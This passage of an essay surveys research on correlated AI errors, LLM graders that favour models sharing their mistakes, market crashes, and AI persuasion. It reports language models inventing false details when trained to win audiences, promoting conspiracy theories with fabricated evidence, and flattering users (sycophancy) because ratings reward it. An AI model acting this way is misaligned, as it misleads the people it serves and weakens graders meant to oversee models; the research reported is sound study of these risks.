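Suppose half the questions in an exam are easy, and every model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. The other half are hard, and the chance is 10 per cent. Two models that answer independently will be right together or wrong together on 82 per cent of the questions. A baseline that uses only their overall accuracy of 50 per cent predicts that this will happen on 50 per cent of the questions, so the other 32 percentage points are counted as evidence that the models are similar.

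Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that studies such as those by Kim and Goel used baselines of this kind. They reanalysed exam data with a statistical model that allows questions to differ in difficulty and some wrong answers to be more tempting than others. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so the two analyses disagree about how much difficulty explains.

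Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models err independently. They count a question as hard if many models get it wrong, so they can't distinguish a hard question from a blind spot that all the models share. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed uncorrelated. The similarity became visible only after they added other companies' models, which got different questions right. In the more varied of the two data sets, the models also fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their strengths. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real similarity.

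The cause of the correlation matters less to a crowd's accuracy than this dispute suggests, because the variance formula uses the plain correlation between errors, whatever produced it. If every model overvalues a company because its accounts are confusing, averaging their estimates leaves the mistake in place, just as it would if they had all learned it from the same website. The cause does matter for finding a remedy. Another model might avoid a blind spot from shared training data, but it may do no better on a question that is hard for everyone.

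Ross and colleagues mention one possible cause of shared errors, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable models come to represent the world internally in the same way. The evidence for it is weaker than it first seemed. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether an image model and a text model pick out the same items as similar. Their ten nearest matches overlapped by 13.5 per cent when there were about a thousand items, but by only 0.8 per cent when there were 15 million. They also found that although stronger language models tended to match image models better, this trend levelled off among recent models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that similarity between close neighbours survives a statistical correction, but the evidence for overall convergence mostly doesn't. Shi, Han and colleagues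 (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed that evidence, so the question is still open. None of these studies measures errors, and two models can give the same wrong answer without representing the world alike.

### Models that check other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. A grader that doesn't have the correct answers judges by its own, so it marks a wrong answer as right when both models make the same error. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a grader marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is different.

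Goel and colleagues tested nine graders on 39 models. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 per cent. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. All nine graders favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This matters for safety because people are likely to rely more on AI graders as models' mistakes get harder for humans to spot. If those mistakes also become more alike, the graders will miss more of them.

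Choosing a grader from another company may not help much. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model and a model from Google's Gemma family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding a second stage of checking improved accuracy by 10 points in the arrangement whose errors differed most from the first judge's, and by 3 points in the one whose errors differed least. Only six arrangements were tested, but the result fits the variance formula, in which a second opinion helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first.

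The same problem can arise inside a single investment firm. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 AI agents build portfolios by different methods and review each other's work. If all the agents run on the same language model, its errors could turn the 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". The methods still use different formulas, so the danger is mainly in the agents' reviews of each other's work.

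### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a group can be worse off if all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than what each used before.

In a small example, two firms hire one person each, in turn, from one strong candidate and two weak ones. An algorithm ranks the strong candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 10 per cent and third 30 per cent. If both firms use it, they hire its top two, so one of them gets the strong candidate 70 per cent of the time. Human recruiters are less accurate, and each ranks the strong candidate first 50 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 30 per cent. But if the first firm's recruiter misses the strong candidate, the second firm's recruiter judges independently and prefers the strong candidate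 to the remaining weak one 60 per cent of the time. Together, the two recruiters find the strong candidate in 50 + 50 × 0.6, or 80 per cent of cases.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider this loss of information a stronger objection to shared algorithms than the more common one, that the same people will be rejected everywhere. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms the firms use. They also point out that a single algorithm could combine the judgements of many others and do at least as well as firms using them separately, though it is unclear whether this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave.

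In these hiring models, once a firm has hired somebody, the next firm must choose someone else, even if it uses the same algorithm. Financial markets lack this protection, so a thousand funds can all buy the same overpriced stock.

### Shared rules in 2007 and 2010

Agents can also damage a market together without sharing a false belief. Between 6 and 9 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history reported record losses. The funds used computer models to buy some shares and hedged by shorting others. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week.

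Khandani and Lo suggest in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* that at least one large fund had to raise cash or reduce its borrowing, perhaps because of losses in unrelated markets. It sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had shorted. This moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and the losses forced some of them to do the same. Khandani and Lo trace the selling to two episodes, the first for 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and the second from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, market makers appear to have pulled back, worsening the price swings. On 10 August, the funds' strategies recovered much of their value.

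The recovery suggests that the funds' models were not badly wrong about what the shares were worth. The funds held similar positions, a form of the crowding Stein described, and this was enough for one fund's need for cash to cause losses at many of them. Khandani and Lo call their account speculative because funds don't disclose their trades, so the two had to infer what happened from prices and trading volumes.

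The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began when a mutual fund company used an algorithm to sell a single large order of contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the algorithm was set to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, an algorithm that took price and time into account, with some help from human traders, took five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the fund sold about 35,000 in less than 14 minutes, ten times as fast.

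High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. But the algorithm responded to the rising volume by selling more, as CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) explains. Buyers grew scarce, the selling spread to individual shares, and the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. Ross and colleagues cite the crash as an example of algorithms that behave similarly failing together. That description fits the later stages better than the start, when one algorithm treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

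### A simulated market with AI advisers

The crashes of 2007 and 2010 raise the question of whether similar opinions or similar trading rules are more dangerous. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage savings for many clients. Each agent forms opinions about 20 large American companies, adjusts its client's portfolio, checks the risk every day and trades immediately. Many agents follow rules that protect clients from losses. Half sell shares when volatility rises above a target, and 30 per cent halve their clients' holdings after a loss of 15 per cent.

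Kohli based the share prices on daily returns from 1990 to 2022. One provider supplies 80.5 per cent of the agents, which was one company's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Opinions from different providers have a correlation of 0.48, the figure from Ross and colleagues, and 40 per cent of the variation in opinions comes from clients' personal circumstances. With these numbers, all the agents' opinions together are equivalent to those of about two independent investors. Splitting the market evenly among countless providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

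Kohli measured how far the agents push the whole market down over five days in the worst 1 per cent of cases. The fall was 0.6 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.4 per cent when they managed 5 per cent and 2.2 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. It was no larger when one provider dominated. An opinion usually favours some shares over others, so agents that act on it sell one company's shares and buy another's, whereas a risk rule makes many agents sell everything at once.

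Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents added. The agents were most dangerous in fast crashes. In 2020, the 20 shares fell by 39.7 per cent from peak to trough, and agents managing a tenth of the market would have deepened that fall by 8.58 percentage points, to about 48 per cent. In 2008, they would have made the final trough slightly shallower, because they sold early and had begun to buy again before prices reached the bottom.

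Concentration did matter when only one provider's agents received false information. A falsely pessimistic signal lasting five days lowered the market by 1.05 per cent when it reached the dominant provider, but by 0.19 per cent when it reached one of ten equal providers. When it reached all providers, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent, regardless of their market shares.

This helps reconcile Kohli's results with those of Ross and colleagues. The market in Ross and colleagues' study had only one stock, so an opinion the agents shared about it applied to the whole market, and agents who sold had no other stock to buy. The study's false commentary also reached every agent, and in Kohli's simulation, using more varied providers doesn't help with that kind of error either.

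### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated price histories and clients, with agents managing 5 per cent of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst market falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No clear effect |
| Random noise in each agent's opinions | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different agents | 52% smaller |
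| A limit on the agents' total trading during heavy selling | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Spread trades, different settings and a limit together | 63% smaller |

The strictest trading limit was in force on 54 per cent of days, so it would be hard to defend as an emergency measure. When a looser limit was combined with the other two changes, it was needed on only 0.7 per cent of days, because those changes had already prevented most of the simultaneous selling. The combination had no measurable cost for clients. In the replay of 2020, it cut the extra fall from 858 basis points to 252, though with a margin of error of 263.

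The best remedy depends on what the agents react to. Giving agents different settings worked well for those that react to volatility, because they all see the same volatility at the same time. Slower trading worked better for agents that react to losses, because selling gradually causes smaller losses and so triggers fewer further sales.

Kohli's agents follow formulas and are not language models. In the baseline, their opinions can shift a portfolio only slightly away from its normal mix, so it isn't surprising that opinions rarely move the whole market. Real advisers might tell every client to sell all their shares, and the test with false information shows that a shared opinion of this kind would matter. The simulation also has no skilled traders who foresee the agents' sales. Such traders might buy when the agents have to sell, which would limit the fall, or they might sell first and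 make it worse.

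## Persuasion and attention: errors that have no price

There is usually no way to profit by betting against a false belief. Suppose a rumour spreads that a town's tap water is unsafe, and a local engineer knows the water is fine. She can say so, but she earns nothing if people believe her. Most rumours also have no set date, like a bond's repayment date, when believers would be forced to notice the mistake. Prediction markets put a price on some beliefs, but only where traders have agreed how and when to settle the question.

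Other people can still make money from the rumour. Say a news site earns £5 from advertisers for every thousand views. An alarming article about the water earns £1,000 from 200,000 views, while a careful article explaining that the water is safe earns £100 from 20,000. The site keeps the money whether or not its readers were right to worry.

The sophisticated agents here are campaigns that want votes, advertisers that want sales, platforms that want people to keep scrolling, and companies that want users to come back to their AI models. Any of them can correct a false belief, or exploit or amplify it for gain.

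Friedman expected losses to drive out those who are wrong. Someone who buys a phone case because of a false description may find out and ask for a refund. A voter who is wrong about crime rates loses almost nothing by it, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result. An audience can therefore stay wrong for years without suffering the losses Friedman expected.

### Training a model to win customers and votes

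In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training language models only on an audience's choices. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

The model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who each commented on both versions and picked one. El and Zou trained the model on the winning versions and, in the variant shown below, also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

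| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

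The models could have been accurate, since they had the source text and instructions to stay truthful. But the readers saw only the finished messages, so they couldn't reward accuracy even if they cared about it. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase on social media from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, so more than 95 per cent of its posts still passed the check. Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require distortion. The paper mainly compares the trained models with untrained ones. Training on randomly chosen messages might also have made a model somewhat less accurate, in which case the audience didn't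 cause the whole change.

The simulated readers were a reasonable guide to real ones in the one case El and Zou checked. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

### Are stronger models more persuasive, more accurate or both?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and most of them discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers used another model to fact-check 466,769 claims and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

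To isolate the effect of size, researchers gave open models of many sizes the same conversational training. The larger models were more persuasive and more accurate. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model raised persuasion by about 1.8 points.

Among commercial models, which each developer trains differently, larger models were no longer reliably more persuasive or more accurate. In one of the experiments, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower, though the two versions are thought to be the same size.

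Instructions alone could produce a similar trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive. With this instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions.

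Lies do not appear to persuade better than facts. When researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion seems to depend on the number of claims, with accuracy falling as a side effect of producing so many.

Training gave a comparable result. In one method, a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 drafts. This raised the open models' persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It also made a Llama model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, so a manipulator doesn't need the strongest model.

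Newer models have overtaken elite debaters at persuading people in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered them cash prizes and paid time to prepare. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

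The people in these conversations could hardly tell when their partner was saying false things. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Even if an audience like this values the truth, it can't penalize a persuader for inaccuracy.

The models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers questioned again five to ten months later. This decline matters a good deal if the concern is a lasting public misconception, but much less if a campaign needs votes within a week.

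### The same model arguing for and against a conspiracy

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI model could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, which are hard to correct. Later experiments have mostly supported this finding. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested such conversations on theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. On a 100-point scale, the conversations reduced belief by about 7 points more than an irrelevant conversation did, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of information did. The effect didn't reliably differ between Republicans and Democrats.

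The effect doesn't seem to depend on people's respect for machines. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found it even when participants thought they were talking to a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI. *Just the Facts* (Costello and Pennycook, 2026) found that larger reductions were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

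In all of these studies, the experimenters wanted the model to argue for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) gave half of their models the opposite instruction. Almost 4,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

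| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change when told to debunk it | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

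This evidence most clearly separates what a model can do from what it is asked to do. Standard GPT-4o could increase people's belief in a falsehood about as much as it could reduce it. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase by roughly two-thirds and barely changed the reduction. The instruction worked partly because the model sometimes argued against the falsehood when it had to stick to facts. In other cases, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

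Although the researchers had given all the recent models permission to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok, which were also among the strongest models of the time, mostly followed the instruction. All four evidently had the skill, so the difference must come from how the companies trained them.

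Truth had some advantages in these experiments. In the first study, debunking moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for promotion. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

Most encouragingly, the share of people who said they would publicly post in support of the theory fell by 24 points after a debunking conversation, but rose by at most 9 points after a conversation promoting it, and even that rise could be chance. A falsehood will spread slowly if people half-believe it but don't repeat it. However, these were practice posts, and people may be less careful on a real platform, where popular posts bring them followers.

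Participants in the first two studies nevertheless thought that the model promoting the conspiracy made better arguments and taught them more. A company that judged its models by such ratings would have rewarded the one promoting the conspiracy.

### Models that agree with their users

User ratings also encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had judged the writer of each chosen post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

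Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one modified to be less agreeable. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right and half a point lower for willingness to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again, so a model that gave better advice would have lost customers.

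This experiment compares two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have judged better with no AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included that comparison. Its 1,500 participants faced decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They all said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with a model before deciding.

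The standard model was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. They also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that the advice would drive people further apart.

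This is probably because even slanted advice contains information. If a friend always praises your plans, you learn to discount the praise but can still use any facts that come with it. A model that Conlon and Schwardmann instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people's views together less, which suggests that people hadn't adjusted for the extra slant. But it didn't push their views significantly further apart than having no chat did.

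Users may like flattery best in moderation, which would explain why the two studies seem to disagree about what users want. Cheng and colleagues compared a normal amount of flattery with very little. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal amount with a great deal, and people in their study found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. If users do prefer moderation, commercial pressure would keep some sycophancy in the models without steadily increasing it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy across 102 other models, which is consistent with this.

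Averages can hide harm to a minority of users. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites evidence that users' conversations last longer when chatbots endorse their delusions. This is only a correlation, and people with strong delusions may talk longer anyway. But if endorsing delusions does prolong conversations, a company that aims for longer conversations will be rewarding that endorsement.

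### Copying a small bias and enlarging it

A model can amplify an error even when nobody is trying to please or persuade anyone. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, although only half of the groups were sadder.

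Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it labelled the faces "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. When they trained the same program on the correct answers, it was right 96 per cent of the time. It could judge the faces accurately, but in the first case its training rewarded it for matching people's answers.

The bias grew because human answers are inconsistent. If people answered at random but said "sad" 53 per cent of the time, a program that did the same would match about 50.2 per cent of their answers, while one that always said "sad" would match 53 per cent. The best predictor therefore turns a slight bias into a complete one, and the program did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on such answers.

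New participants then judged faces and saw the biased program's answer after each of their own. Their first answers drifted from 50 per cent "more sad" to 61 per cent by the last round. Answers did not drift this way when other people took the program's place. People changed their answer in 33 per cent of cases when the program disagreed with them, but in only 11 per cent when another person did.

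The influence can also help. In a task about moving dots, an algorithm that always gave the right answer reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm made people more biased, and they underestimated how much it had affected them.

Training on the truth is an obvious remedy where developers know the truth, as they did with the faces. But for many questions people ask chatbots, developers have little to train on except human judgements. In hiring, for example, they have no answer key showing which applicant would have done the job best. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly.

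### Notes that opponents both find helpful

The social media platform X rewards correction without having the right answers to check against. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. AI programs have been able to write notes since September 2025, but only people can rate them.

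X's own team describes the rules for AI writers in Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A writer's daily allowance depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes)/all rated notes

A program's hit rate is the number of its notes that raters find helpful minus the number they find unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes, leaving out those that too few people have seen. If raters find 25 of 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, and don't agree on the other 70, the hit rate is 20 per cent and the program may publish 500 notes a day. At 10 per cent, it may publish only 50. Writers who are often wrong therefore lose influence, much as Friedman thought bad speculators would.

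In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes that X showed, and used only 22 per cent of the volunteers' ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research which found that reposts drop by 46 per cent once a note appears, so the AI writer is correcting errors on a large scale. X is assessing its own product, though it has published the code and the ratings.

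An independent test supports this. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. The advantage was smaller among strongly partisan raters, especially on the right.

X nevertheless showed only 13 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored somewhat higher than the human ones.

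Agreement between opponents is only a stand-in for truth. One study cited by Miller and colleagues rated 97 per cent of notes about Covid and vaccines entirely accurate, so the two often coincide. But the system can't correct a mistake that both sides share, and it will hold back an accurate note that one side refuses to accept.

Many users skip the volunteers and ask X's chatbot, Grok. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a study by Renault and colleagues, who counted 1.56 million requests to Grok and another AI service, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The Grok-3 model agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time on 188 posts that professional fact-checkers had also judged. *Asking Grok* (2026) gives the figure as about 54 per cent.

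The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3 per cent of the time, so Grok-3 agreed with a professional nearly as often as another professional would have. The comparison is a weaker measure of how often Grok-3 was right, because many of these posts had no agreed answer.

### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

A politician who repeats a popular falsehood has much less reason to fear its exposure than a trader riding a bubble has to fear a crash. The trader must sell before the bubble bursts. If the public eventually learns the truth, the politician may lose some trust but will already have won the election.

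A share also has a single price for optimists and pessimists, whereas beliefs can differ from one person to the next. A platform or a chatbot can therefore please two opposing groups by telling each that it is right. The groups' errors might cancel out in the average of an opinion poll even as everyone became more mistaken.

Correcting a belief is in one respect easier than correcting a price. Julian Robertson was right about technology shares but still had to close his fund. A fact-checker who is right too early may be ignored, but doesn't face growing losses or need patient investors.

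But one large sale changes the price everybody sees, whereas a conversation changes one person's mind. AI lowers the cost of each conversation for manipulators as well as fact-checkers, but people still have to want to take part. The conversations in the study with the debaters typically lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would talk politics with an AI for that long without being paid. A Community Note takes a few seconds to read and appears beneath the post, so it can also reach people who weren't looking for a correction.

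## Incentives and rules that favour correction

A skilled trader who sees a share worth 60 trading at 90 compares the profit from selling now with the profit from holding a little longer. Encouraging correction requires changing that comparison. Some remedies lower the cost of waiting for the price to correct, and others make it harder to profit from the error in the meantime. Developers of AI agents can also choose what the agents learn from and what they are rewarded for.

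### A date when the bet pays out

A contract in a prediction market pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract trades at 70 cents although the event has only a 50 per cent chance of happening. The opposite contract costs 30 cents and is worth 50 cents on average. A trader who buys it and holds it until the date gains 67 per cent on average, whatever the crowd believes in the meantime. A trader who buys at 70 cents to follow the crowd can expect to profit only by selling to someone else at a higher price before the date.

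A distant settlement date gives traders much less reason to correct a price. If the contract settles in ten years, the same expected gain comes to 5.2 per cent a year, barely more than a deposit at 5 per cent, and the bet loses everything half the time. Small errors are even harder to correct. If a contract costs 3 cents and the event has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the opposite contract costs 97 cents and is worth 99 on average, a gain of about 2 per cent. That is a good return over a week but a poor one over a year, unless the exchange pays interest on the money tied up.

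Traders make large profits from errors in these markets. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that arbitrage on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market, earned about $40 million in roughly a year. Suppose contracts on three rival candidates cost 50, 30 and 30 cents. Only one can pay out, so a program that sells all three collects $1.10 and owes at most $1. This takes arithmetic and speed but no knowledge of politics. The sales push the total back toward $1, but they don't necessarily bring any of the three prices closer to that candidate's real chances.

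An old bias also persists on the American exchange Kalshi, where contracts on unlikely outcomes are too expensive. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found that prices there became more accurate as the closing date approached, as one would expect when traders have less time to wait for payment. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents still lost more than 60 per cent of their money. The study compares traders who post offers with traders who accept them, not programs with people, so it can't show whether automation has reduced the bias.

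In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested manipulation by placing random trades in 817 markets on Manifold and following the prices. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more volume and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. Manifold uses play money, so traders had less reason to correct the prices than they would on an exchange that pays cash.

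A manipulator can also attack the settlement instead of the price, so a settlement date encourages accurate trading only if traders trust whoever decides the outcome. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States settled as "yes" although the two countries had signed nothing. Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on Polymarket's disputed outcomes, and one of them reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes in this case.

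Even a reliable settlement date doesn't prevent a bubble from forming beforehand. Ouyang and Sui's language-model traders knew that the experimenters would buy back every share for 14 after 20 periods, but several models still paid far more than that.

### Patient money and longer pay

When an overpriced asset has no settlement date, anyone betting against it needs capital that clients can't withdraw early. Otherwise, as Shleifer and Vishny warned, clients may take their money out before the price falls.

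Managers' pay can discourage correction even when clients are patient. Suppose a share rises from 90 to 120 in the first year and falls to 60 in the second, and a manager receives a fifth of each year's gain. Ignoring dividends and fees, a manager who buys one share and holds it for both years gets 6 for the first year and keeps it after the second, although the client has lost 30. A manager who shorts the share at 90 gets nothing for the first year and may not keep the job long enough to collect for the second.

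If the client pays a fifth of the combined gain over both years, the buyer gets nothing and the short seller gets 6. But a manager who buys at 90, sells at 120 and then holds cash also gets 6, without a frightening loss halfway through. Longer pay periods stop rewarding managers who are still holding when the price crashes, but they don't make it any less attractive to buy into a bubble and sell in time. Hoare's Bank used its partners' own money, which is very patient capital, to ride the South Sea bubble.

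Paul Woolley, in *Why Are Financial Markets So Inefficient and Exploitative*, a chapter of a 2010 London School of Economics report, blames mispricing, bubbles and crashes on investors' use of fund managers who know more than they do and want different things. He concludes that investors should change the contracts and instructions they give managers. One way to do this would be to judge managers by the dividends and profits of the companies they own, which a rising share price doesn't increase. That suits a pension fund that will hold shares for 30 years, but a saver who needs the money in two years cares about the resale price, and so will the saver's manager.

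### Cheaper short selling

Abreu and Brunnermeier's rule for selling can be extended to show what cheaper short selling would achieve. An owner should sell once the crash hazard h exceeds (g − r)/β. A short seller also pays the lender a yearly fee, f, so she needs

h > (g − r + f)/β

Suppose again that the price grows 10 percentage points a year faster than a deposit and that a crash would cut the price by 40 per cent. The owner sells when the hazard reaches 0.25. With a fee of 4 per cent a year, the short seller waits until it reaches 0.35. Between those levels, skilled traders do best to neither own nor short the share, which leaves enthusiasts to set the price. Abolishing the fee closes this gap, but skilled traders still prefer to own the share while the hazard is below 0.25. Cheaper short selling therefore helps mainly in the late stages of a bubble.

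Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, found that the bans on short selling many countries imposed during the 2007–09 financial crisis made shares harder to trade and slowed the adjustment of prices, especially to bad news. But allowing more short selling does not guarantee correct prices. Haruvy and Noussair (2006), in *The Effect of Short Selling on Bubbles and Crashes in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, found that looser limits on short selling lowered prices in laboratory markets but did not make them track value. People who misjudge value can also sell short, and with enough short selling, prices in the experiments could end up too low.

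### A signal to sell together

Skilled traders who can't burst a bubble alone could do it together if a signal, such as a central bank announcing that shares are overpriced, led them all to sell at once. An early announcement could prevent much damage, because the crash gets larger the longer a bubble lasts.

The signal can easily fail. In December 1996, Alan Greenspan asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed up asset values too far. The Nasdaq index then nearly quadrupled before peaking in March 2000. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a failed signal can even prolong a bubble.

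A signal that works can also do harm. In the model, the crash is instantaneous whatever sets it off, so it can't be used to compare the harm from sudden and slow falls. Real funds borrow, and many investors have rules that make them sell after a loss. A fall that takes one morning gives them no time to find other money. AI agents might all read an announcement within the same second.

Publishing information regularly may be safer than waiting to issue one dramatic warning. Figures on total short positions, for example, would help traders learn of an error at about the same time, and learning together shortened bubbles in both the model and the clock games. But openness could also help a cartel like the one formed by Dou and colleagues' algorithms, because members who cheat are easier to spot when everyone can see who traded.

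### What a learning trader has lived through

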